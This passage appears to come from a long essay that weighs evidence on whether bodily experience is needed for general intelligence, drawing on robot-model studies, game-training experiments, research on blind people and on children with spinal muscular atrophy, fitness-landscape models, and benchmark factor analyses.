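- They can restrict which weights change. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes a model that learned to write its movements in ordinary language and adjusted only a small set of added weights. It lost little on tests with questions about images. π0.5, which had trained on a mixture, did much worse on most of them.
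- They can repair the model afterwards. *Bring Back Language to Actions* proposes combining the weights of the robot-trained model with those of the original, with no further training.

Model size probably matters too. After training on images and robot data, the smallest version of PaLM-E, with 12 billion weights, lost about 87% of its score on language tasks, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4%. Most recent tests used models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, so large models may lose less than the models in those tests.

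*Embodied-R1.5* offers the most encouraging result for the learning claim. After embodied training, its 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as before on seven general vision tests and improved on two of them, MMMU and ScienceQA, which ask questions from school and university subjects. But this compares the model only with its original version, and a copy trained for as long on other kinds of reasoning about images might have improved as much or more.

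*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026 by the robot company Generalist, describes a model trained "from the ground up" on physical experience. Given a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded in 59% of trials across ten simple tasks. Ten small updates to its weights, on five minutes of data per task, raised this to 83%. The researchers also taught it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush and then gave it a dustpan, which it used to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. They tested only physical tasks. A model like this would be a good candidate for testing whether physical experience reduces the amount of text a model needs. Researchers could train it on text and see whether it learned to answer written questions from fewer books than a model starting from nothing.

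### Practice in games and simulated worlds

Simulated experience is much cheaper to collect than robot data, and the best-controlled evidence about general reasoning comes from games. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on two games. In Snake, the model looked at a board and named the best and worst next moves for reaching an apple. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and decided whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. It earned a reward for each right answer. The researchers then tested it on mathematics problems with pictures, although the training contained no equations or worked solutions.

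They also ran several controls with Snake, each on the same base model:

| Training | Mathematics | Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Rewards for matching random moves | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
| Copying the right answers, without rewards | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |
| Rewards, board described in words only | 48.5% | 80.1% | 50.3% |
| Rewards, board shown in words and pictures | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |

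The controls rule out some uninteresting explanations for the gain. Random rewards produced almost no improvement, so the model had to learn to play, and copying answers made it worse in two of the three areas. But the gain in mathematics proper was under two points, and most of the improvement was on the block scenes. The model got most of that improvement without seeing the board, so it is hard to credit visual or bodily experience.

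Xie and colleagues report that a model trained on both games beat a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on mathematics. On the mathematics tests the scores were nearly equal, at 50.6% for the game-trained model and 50.1% for the mathematics-trained one. The large gap was in geometry, where the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8% on one test. The original model had scored 45.6% on that test, so the mathematics training may have broken the way it gave its answers.

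Snake has no weight or friction, so playing it is not bodily experience. The model in this study hardly even interacted with the game, because a separate program played it and the model only judged the resulting positions. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) let the model's own moves decide what it saw next. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same method, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems, and gave all three copies 3,100 reasoning puzzles.

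| Training | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming problems | 58.98% |
| Mathematics problems | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

This is close to the comparison that the learning claim needs, but the games don't involve a body. Training on games gave scores 1.19 points higher than training on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts for the choice of puzzles but not for random variation between training runs, which can easily change a score by a point. Some of the puzzles were also games. Results on separate tests of competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive.

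Similar studies mostly find that practice on games and puzzles can modestly improve reasoning on other tasks. *Game-RL* (2025) found improvements of 1.16 to 3.82% on unfamiliar games and gains in general visual reasoning. *Stratagem* (2026), in which language models learned by playing against themselves, reported gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of artificial tasks became better at tracking the structure of mathematics problems, but it still needed practice in mathematics to carry out the steps.

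If a game on a grid can do this, a gain from practice with a simulated body might come from planning several moves ahead, and the body might have contributed nothing. Researchers could check by training one copy of a model on a game with realistic physics and another copy on a game that is equally hard to plan but has no physics.

Google DeepMind has the tools for something like this. SIMA 2, an agent from November 2025 built on the company's Gemini model, sees a three-dimensional game on the screen and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 generates explorable worlds from written descriptions, and DeepMind has put SIMA 2 into some of them. SIMA 2 is at least loosely embodied under the definition used here, because its characters have bodies that walls and floors constrain. DeepMind's announcement focused on how well the agent follows instructions in unfamiliar games. The results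 show that a general model can learn to act in simulated worlds, but not that acting there made it better at anything else.

Generated worlds also complicate the question of where an agent's knowledge comes from. Genie 3 learned how things move largely from video. If an agent practised in its worlds and became better at explaining why shelves collapse, that knowledge would have come originally from passive data, which the simulator had turned into something the agent could explore. Defenders of embodiment could still count this as a success, because the agent needed a simulated body to benefit. But it would support the cost claim more than the learning claim, since a better way of learning directly from the video might have worked too.

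### Too little data or a real limit

Robot models have had very little data to learn from. Ma and colleagues estimate that all the public recordings of remotely operated robots total about 20,000 hours. Fifty people spent a year recording DROID, one of the better-known collections, which contains 350 hours, or seven hours per person. For comparison, someone reading 250 words a minute, or roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, would need 500 million hours to read the 10¹³ tokens in LeCun's 2024 calculation.

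| Data | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| Text for a large language model, at human reading speed | 500,000,000 |
| HumanNet, a collection of web video of people | 1,000,000 |
| Egocentric-100K, video from factory workers' glasses | 100,000 |
| All public robot recordings | 20,000 |
| DROID | 350 |

An hour of reading and an hour of robot video don't contain the same amount of useful information, so the ratio of 25,000 to 1 is only a rough guide. Companies also have private data. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports that Generalist's previous model, GEN-1, trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction, which is still a thousandth of the reading time.

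Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (August 2026) covered a robotics conference in Beijing. Although the headline refers to several experts, the five-year figure came from Zhang Jianzhong, head of the chip company Moore Threads. Zhang argued that data about the physical world is scarce and that most vision-language-action models have only about seven billion weights, while earlier language models had already reached a hundred billion. He expects progress to require thousands of graphics processors, which his company sells. At the same conference, Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich suggested that robots could need much less data if they learned the purpose of an action by watching people, instead of just copying the movements.

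Generalist's results give a rough check on Zhang's figure. The company compares the 59% that GEN-1.5 scored after one demonstration with the 45% that GPT-3 averaged on language tasks after one example. GPT-3 came out in 2020, which would put robots about six years behind. But the two sets of tasks have nothing in common, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

Because data on bodily experience is scarce, the lack of evidence that such experience improves general reasoning is hard to interpret. Models may have had too little of it, and Kareer and colleagues found that one kind of benefit can be absent with small amounts of data and appear with larger ones. In many of the experiments, forgetting would also have hidden any gain. So the results so far don't show that bodily experience can't improve general reasoning. But defenders of the learning claim can't attribute the missing gain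 to too little data indefinitely.

Some of the work needed to settle this would cost fairly little. Zheng and colleagues have already trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human movement. Someone could repeat that series with enough ordinary text mixed in to prevent forgetting, train a matching series on the same videos without the hand movements, and give every model written questions about objects, tools and accidents. If the models trained with the movements pulled further ahead as the hours increased, the learning and cost claims would have their first good evidence. If robot skill kept rising while the two series scored about the same on the written questions, too little data would become a less convincing explanation for the lack of a gain.

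## Evidence from people and animals with missing senses or movement

If a person or animal grows up without a kind of experience that most others get but still acquires an ability, that experience isn't necessary for the ability, at least in a learner that has everything else. Failure to acquire it is harder to interpret, because an illness that damages the eyes or limbs can also damage the brain, and a child who can't move is also brought up differently.

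### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on ten pairs of kittens. They raised the kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a central post, while its partner rode in a small gondola that moved with it. Both kittens saw much the same changes in the stripes, but only the walking kitten caused them.

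A normal kitten lowered towards a table stretches out its paws before it touches the surface. The walkers did this, but the riders did not, nor did they blink at approaching objects. Another test used the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one half and a drop beneath the other. Each walker stepped onto the shallow side in all 12 of its trials, while the riders chose that side about half the time, as they would by chance.

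The kittens that rode could see, since their eyes followed moving objects, and they could walk about in the dark between sessions. They had missed only the experience of seeing the view change as they walked, and they caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light. In 1970, Hein and colleagues had each kitten walk with one eye open and ride with the other eye open. The same kitten then passed the tests with its walking eye and failed them with its riding eye, which ruled out the explanation that riding had simply made kittens timid.

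Most of the abilities the riders lacked were sensorimotor, so the experiment supports the control claim better than the learning claim. The visual cliff is a partial exception, because a kitten could fail it by not perceiving depth. But Walk and colleagues suspected in 1988 that the riders had been paying too little attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings could tell the deep side from the shallow one without having walked in the light, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to could not. A network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video can less easily ignore parts of it, because every part it predicts badly adds to its error.

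Held's experiments on adults also drew objections. In 1958, he and Hein had volunteers look at their hands through a prism that shifted the view sideways. The volunteers learned to correct for the shift if they moved their own hands, but not if an experimenter moved their hands for them. Several other laboratories later found that people could adapt with passive movement, or with none. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field agreed that self-produced movement helps people adapt but isn't essential. This view is closer to the cost claim than to the learning claim.

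### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind can show how much language conveys about the visible world, especially about colour, which has no equivalent in touch or hearing. The philosopher John Locke believed a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but wrongly think yellow is a texture.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that is higher when people use few words and agree on them.

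| Feature | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sorting | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, the easiest feature to describe. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said that a hippopotamus has fur, which would be a good guess for most land mammals. Just over half said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, and most sighted people said that sharks have skin.

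The researchers acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out another explanation, which goes back to Locke. On this account, blind people know from touch what "round" means, so they learn as much from a description of a shape as anyone else does, but they have nothing to connect with "white". *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) provides some evidence that touch matters. When participants had to express a word by gesture alone, blind people produced gestures as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, but less often for animals.

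A second study by Kim's group, published in 2021, separated facts about colour from reasoning about it. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow. But blind participants agreed with sighted ones that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two books. The two groups also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, which nobody could have seen or read about. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports that quite a few blind participants thought polar bears were black, reasoning that black absorbs heat. Sighted participants said they were white, to blend in with the snow. Both explanations rely on the idea that an animal's colour can help it survive.

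Language therefore seems to teach blind people the principles of colour better than it teaches them individual facts. It also leaves out some detail about animals' sizes. On average, both groups in the 2019 study ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

#### A language model takes the same test

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. For half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book, colours help the object serve its purpose, and for the other half, such as an instruction manual, they don't.

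All of them assigned more colours to the first kind of object, by about the same margin. Individual blind participants' estimates had a mean correlation of 0.59 with the sighted average, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual blind and sighted people. When asked about instruction manuals, the model wrote in its explanation, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had presumably seen none. The researchers describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but the study of word ratings described earlier classed GPT-4 as trained on images too, so it isn't certain that the model had learned only from language.

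Hauptman and colleagues note that language models now do better than many blind people on arbitrary facts, such as that axolotls are pink. A likely reason is the amount of text the models are trained on. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 330 million words, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the 10¹³ training tokens in LeCun's 2024 calculation. People therefore have to infer much of what is stated in a model's training text. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about why objects have the colours they do or relies on its much larger memory.

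### Children who have never crawled

Infants who have found a toy several times in one place often keep looking there even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes a study of this task in infants of eight and a half months. Those who could crawl, or had moved around in a baby-walker, did better than those who had never moved around by themselves. If moving around is necessary for learning about space, children who never crawl should have lasting trouble with it.

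Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord controlling muscles. Children with type 2 can usually sit but cannot crawl or walk. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière report three experiments from their own laboratory with toddlers who had type 2 and had never driven a powered wheelchair. In the first, 12 toddlers looked for an object under one of several cups after the tray had turned halfway round, and did as well as healthy children of the same age. In the second, 14 toddlers had to locate an object after it had moved out of sight, and did better than the healthy children. In the third, 12 French-speaking toddlers understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did and were better at producing them, especially "in front of" and "behind".

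One proposed explanation is that these children depend on other people to fetch and move things, so they need precise words. A toddler who says the ball is behind the chair and watches a parent look there is using someone else's body to explore. Another proposed explanation is that they pay closer attention. In the second experiment, they were slower than healthy children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the next, which muscle weakness alone wouldn't explain. Either way, children do not seem to need to move around by themselves to learn to think and talk about space.

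The evidence about older children is also fairly good. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review, summarises a 2002 study by von Gontard and colleagues in which 96 patients aged 6 to 18 had normal intelligence, and the adolescents scored higher than the comparison group. But 128 of the 261 patients in the original sample had died, most of them with type 1, the most severe form common in the study, so the survivors may not have been typical.

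Drugs now keep many more children with type 1 alive, but the results for these children are less encouraging. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) reported on 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months. Fourteen of them (44%) scored below 85 on a cognitive test, compared with about 16% of children in general. Cognitive scores did not correlate significantly with overall motor function, but they had a correlation of 0.647 with fine motor skill, mainly use of the hands.

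Defenders of the learning claim could argue that handling objects matters more for thinking than moving around. That would also explain why the toddlers with type 2, who could reach for cups, did so well. But tests for children this young often require them to handle toys, so weak hands can lower a score without affecting thought, as Biagi and colleagues acknowledge. The disease may also affect the brain directly. A correlation in 32 children isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

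#### Understanding actions one can't perform

Adults who lose a skill provide evidence about whether understanding an action depends on still being able to do it. After a stroke, some people develop apraxia and can no longer show how to use a hammer, even though their muscles work. Patients who are worse at performing actions also tend to be worse at recognising them, but some can still recognise and name actions they can't perform. Because these patients learned the actions with working bodies, their cases provide little evidence about whether a learner needs a body.

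People born without arms, or with very short ones, are a better test of learning. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that such people could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm movements as well as anyone else. They had learned to do this by watching, although they could still move their heads, trunks and often their legs and feet.

### Helen Keller and the water pump

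Turing used Helen Keller as evidence that a machine could learn without legs or eyes, and people still cite her to argue that language is enough. In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev trace a recent version of this claim to the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued in 2021 that language can make up for missing senses. They reply that Keller's education depended on the senses she still had.

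Keller had 19 months of seeing, hearing and moving around before she lost her sight and hearing. In her autobiography, she wrote that she remembered one word from that time, "water", and kept making a sound for it after she had lost the rest of her speech. Several years later, her teacher Anne Sullivan spelled the word into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, points out that Keller described connecting the letters with a "wonderful cool something" that she felt. She linked a symbol to a sensation, which is almost exactly what Harnad means by grounding.

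But Keller's story doesn't show that touch was essential either. Touch was her main channel for language, so learning any word would have involved it. She later wrote about many things she could have learned only from other people's words, much as blind people reason about colour. Her life is good evidence that someone can learn a great deal from a little direct experience and a lot of language, but we can't tell from it how much she would have learned from language without the direct experience.

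Four deaf-blind students from a boarding school in Zagorsk, in the Soviet Union, graduated from Moscow State University, and officials presented them as people who had never had sight, hearing or language. Efimov and colleagues write that all four had learned to speak before losing those senses, and that each still had some sight or hearing. Dubrovsky, one of those colleagues, was a leading critic of the official account, so this is one side of the dispute.

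### Separate brain networks for language and reasoning

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies whether people think in language. Brain scans show that a network, usually in the left hemisphere, responds strongly when people read or listen to sentences but very little when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Difficult problems engage a different network. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language after brain damage, can still do sums, play chess and work out what causes what. Adults can therefore do much of their reasoning without language.

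How the brain divides up its work doesn't determine what a network can learn from text. Critics of language models infer that a system trained on text has learned to talk rather than to think, but the mathematical results of 2026 would be hard to explain if that were true. Fellous and colleagues, who say that language is not synonymous with thought, ask whether AI should keep reasoning in a module separate from language.

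The finding also does little to support the claim that intelligence needs a body. The brain areas most active during logic problems are largely distinct from those that control the hands, so the argument that separates reasoning from language would also separate it from movement. Defenders of the learning claim can reply that adults may reason without the motor areas but still have needed movement as children to learn how. Scans of adults can't test that, and the children with spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence.

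### How far the cases apply to machines

Every person and animal described here had some kind of body. Blind people have hands, the toddlers who couldn't crawl could reach and speak, and Keller could feel the water. These cases can refute the claim that sight or walking is necessary for a particular ability. But learning without some senses or movements doesn't show that learning is possible without any, so the cases can't refute the broader claim that a learner needs at least one way to sense and act.

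People with missing senses or movement still inherit brains shaped by the evolution of their ancestors' bodies. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind have brain areas specialised for living things, much as sighted people do, even though the two groups judge the similarity of birds differently. If natural selection prepared these areas, a blind person may need much less experience to learn about animals than a network that starts with random weights. So a person's success without one kind of experience doesn't guarantee that a machine could succeed without it.

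A person's failure doesn't reliably predict a machine's either, since a machine can read far more than any blind person and forget less of it. With a machine, unlike a child, researchers can also leave out bodily experience entirely, or give a copy the same views without control over them, as Held and Hein did with the riding kittens.

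## Judging whether intelligence has one peak or several

Blind and sighted adults make similar judgements about colour although they learned about it in different ways. Machines might likewise reach general intelligence by a route that no person could take. They might also get stuck on the way, with impressive abilities that are not general. The fitness landscape, a picture used by evolutionary biologists, helps to separate these two possibilities.

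### The landscape picture

In 1932, the American geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as movement over a landscape. Each point stands for a combination of genes, and its height represents how well organisms with that combination survive and reproduce. Natural selection pushes a population uphill but not down, so a population can stay on a low hill even when a higher one is nearby.

For AI, let a position on the map be a mix of abilities, let height be general competence, and let training be the climb. A peak is then a mix of abilities that small changes in training can't improve at a fixed budget. An invented map with two peaks shows how this works, with *x* for symbolic skill, such as mathematics and programming, and *y* for bodily skill:

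*f*(*x*, *y*) = 10 × exp(−((*x* − 3)² + *y*²)/2) + 12 × exp(−((*x* − 2)² + (*y* − 4)²)/2)

Each term describes a round hill. One hill is 10 high with its top at (3, 0), and the other is 12 high with its top at (2, 4). Both fall to about 14% of their full height at a distance of 2 from the top.

| Position | What it stands for | Height |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No skill of either kind | 0.1 |
| (3, 0) | High symbolic skill, no bodily skill | 10.0 |
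| (2.5, 2) | Halfway between the peaks | 2.6 |
| (2, 4) | Some symbolic skill, high bodily skill | 12.0 |

At (0, 0), the ground rises about 150 times more steeply towards symbolic skill than towards bodily skill. A climber who always takes the steepest way up therefore follows the *x* axis and stops near (3, 0), where every small step leads down. On the best route from there to the higher peak, competence drops to about 2.6, so a developer would have to accept a model losing about three-quarters of its competence before it gained any. A climber who starts at (0, 2), with some bodily skill already, goes straight up to (2, 4), so on this map what a learner learns first determines which peak it reaches.

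A map like this is consistent with two conclusions. One is that there are several general intelligences with different strengths, and that a model without a body can reach one of them. The other is that the language route ends on a lower peak that isn't general intelligence. Which is right depends on how high a peak must be to count as general, and the shape of the map doesn't determine that. If the threshold is 8, both peaks qualify, and if it is 11, only (2, 4) does.

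The answer also depends on what height measures. If it measures general competence, and that includes physical tasks such as washing dishes, then bodily skill raises it by definition, which is the task claim again. For the learning claim to hold, the peak with bodily skill must still be higher when height measures only non-physical abilities.

### How the picture can mislead

The best peak to aim for depends on the budget. Suppose each unit of either skill costs one unit of money. A developer with 3 units can afford (3, 0) but only the foot of the higher hill, so staying with symbolic skill is the right choice. With a little over 5 units, the developer can afford a point on the higher hill's slope that is more than 10 high, so bodily skill becomes worth paying for, even though the top costs 6. A larger budget can also change the landscape. Robot training removed most of the language ability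 of the smallest version of PaLM-E but very little from the largest, so the valley between the hills may be much shallower for a large model.

A peak also traps only a search that moves in small steps. Unlike Wright's populations, developers can attach a trained controller to a language model, average the weights of two models, or start again with different data.

Adding a dimension can remove a peak altogether. Suppose models can also get better at learning from practice in simulated worlds, and let *z* measure that skill from 0 to 1. Suppose too that general competence is

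(1 − *z*) × *f*(*x*, *y*) + *z* × *g*(*x*, *y*), where *g*(*x*, *y*) = 15 × exp(−((*x* − 2)² + (*y* − 4)²)/50)

The function *g* is a single broad hill with its top at (2, 4). At (3, 0), *f* is 10.0 and *g* is 10.7, so a model there can improve by raising *z*. It seemed stuck only because the map left out *z*. When *z* reaches 1, only the broad hill remains, and the model can climb to (2, 4) without ever losing competence.

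The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher raised a general form of this objection with Wright. A flat spot is a peak only if the land curves down from it in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, a flat spot would be a peak half the time with one dimension, but only about once in a thousand times with ten. Abilities aren't random in this way, so the calculation doesn't prove that AI's landscape has few peaks. But minds have far more than two abilities, so a peak on a two-axis drawing is weak evidence of a peak among all of them.

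### Ranking minds on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the map's assumption that general competence is a single number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Since there are enormously many of both, they argue that any weighting that gives one score is arbitrary.

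Two reasonable ways of weighting the same scores can rank a machine and a person differently. Suppose the machine scores 95 on mathematics and 20 on housework, and the person scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the person wins by 65 to 57.5. With three-quarters of the weight on mathematics, the machine wins by about 76 to 62.5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence can be superhuman in some fields and still make errors that few people would make, even in those fields. One of their examples is an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such errors don't necessarily show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan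 Schneider, who describes current chatbots as "savant systems", and they doubt that AI will ever pass through a stage of being humanlike overall.

On this view, neither failing to fold a shirt nor scoring high on an IQ test settles whether a model has general intelligence. The view therefore allows for general intelligence without a body. But it does not refute the learning claim, because that claim is about particular abilities, which researchers can test one at a time without computing an overall score.

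The argument against ranking also has limits. If one system does better than another on every task, every set of positive weights ranks it higher. If abilities tend to rise and fall together, different weightings will mostly give the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Researchers can measure how strong those correlations are.

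In a personal statement included in the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan argues that "AGI" once meant a machine with a human-like ability to learn new tasks, and now means a system that can do most economically valuable work. Kanan expects people to retire the term and prefers to divide AI into two kinds. The first, which current systems are on the way to becoming, is something like the ship's computer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which can answer almost anything and act through software but has no goals of its own. The second, human-like AI, would have to learn continually from its own experience, simulate outcomes internally instead of "talking to think", and have some form of embodiment for grounding. Kanan predicts that the first human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s and won't be language models.

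Under the economic definition, Kanan has described two general intelligences, one of which needs no body. Under the older definition, the ship's computer is on a lower peak. Only one of Kanan's three requirements concerns a body, and the statement gives no evidence that the other two depend on having one. A software agent that updated its weights every night from that day's work would be learning continually without a body. Kanan also wrote in 2025 that these systems' creativity is limited to mixing old ideas in new ways. After the AI proofs of 2026, that can be true only in a sense that also covers most human mathematics.

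Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, come closer to the idea of a single peak. They argue that humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, need language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. Many animals have all of these except complex language, so Pothos and Widdows see no difference in kind between human and animal intelligence. They attribute chatbots' present limits to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. Animals and chatbots would then fall short of the same peak for different reasons.

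In 2026 a system with no body produced mathematics close to a complex scientific theory, which is awkward for this position. Pothos and Widdows could reply that their list describes how people came to do such work, but then it wouldn't show what a machine needs. They also say that we wouldn't call a person intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, because nearly everyone can. If they are right, that is a reason not to count bodily skill as part of general competence, even though most machines still lack it.

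### Whether text and images lead to the same place

If intelligence has only one peak, models that learn from different kinds of data should become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, whether they learned from text, images or something else. Some people have taken this to mean that text is enough, since every kind of data would lead to the same representation.

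*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examined Huh and colleagues' evidence for it. The original test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each item, the researchers found the ten pictures closest to its picture and the ten captions closest to its caption. The item's score was the share of the ten that appeared in both groups, so two matches gave 0.2. In Koepke and colleagues' rerun, the average was 0.135 for one pair of models, against about 0.01 for random choices. Huh and colleagues had found that the score rose as language models improved.

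In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's closest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The nearest match to a photograph of a car might be any other car, and the same goes for its caption. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

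Some drop in agreement was expected, because two models are much less likely to pick the same ten items from 15 million than from 1,024. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with collections of one million and 15 million. Agreement between text and images held steady only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

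Sparse captions explain only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for another set of pictures, and agreement between text and image models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, these models then reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two good vision models. The latest language models, ranked by reasoning tests, also no longer followed the original upward trend. Koepke and colleagues compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of animal perceives it. For example, a tick's world consists largely of warmth, and a bat's of echoes.

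Some of the similarity between models may have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measures how similar language models are to one another, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Networks with the same basic design start out alike, and training makes them less similar.

The hypothesis has also gained some support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share structure fine enough to reflect subtle distinctions in human judgements. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) suggests why agreement might be partial. It models data as having levels, where different languages and kinds of data share the abstract levels but not surface details such as vocabulary. If so, models should agree about the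 abstract levels and differ on the surface details, which fits what Koepke and colleagues found.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide the most striking support because they intervened in the networks instead of only comparing them. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a single rotation to line up one model's directions with another's, and tested it on other words.

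In one test, researchers took the change from "dog" to "elephant" inside a language model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's activations for one half of a picture showing two dogs. Over many such swaps with four language models, three of them trained only on text, the vision-language model reported the new object in the altered half 92% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% without the change.

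The vision-language model had been trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers trained without text. The rotated direction pushed the classifier towards the intended category in all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, and raised the odds of that category about twentyfold on average. On the logarithmic scale they used, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase also went to related categories, so the information transferred was again mostly coarse.

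Even those classifiers learned from labels based on human categories. Vision networks trained without labels showed no such match with language models, so part of what the models share may come from the way people categorize the world.

Neither Koepke and colleagues nor Murphy and Brostow included a network trained on forces and movements, so their results are little evidence of what a body would add. Models with similar representations can also differ in competence, just as two people can agree about which animals are alike when only one of them can treat a sick horse. The tests modestly support the idea that different kinds of data teach the same broad categories, but a peak depends on what a model can do with those categories.

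### One factor behind the benchmarks

Scores on different tests are a more direct measure of competence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that does well at one kind of task usually does well at others.

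Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904 and proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now often describe it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share of the variation that this sum accounts for is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

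One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human test batteries, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The share is higher for AI models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of AI models that had scores in July 2026 on all of the 12 benchmarks it used. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81%. The actual share was 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so their results are not fully independent.

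Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for this pattern, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the explanation it calls deep, one underlying ability drives all the scores. In the one it calls contingent, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that AI competence is close to a single number.

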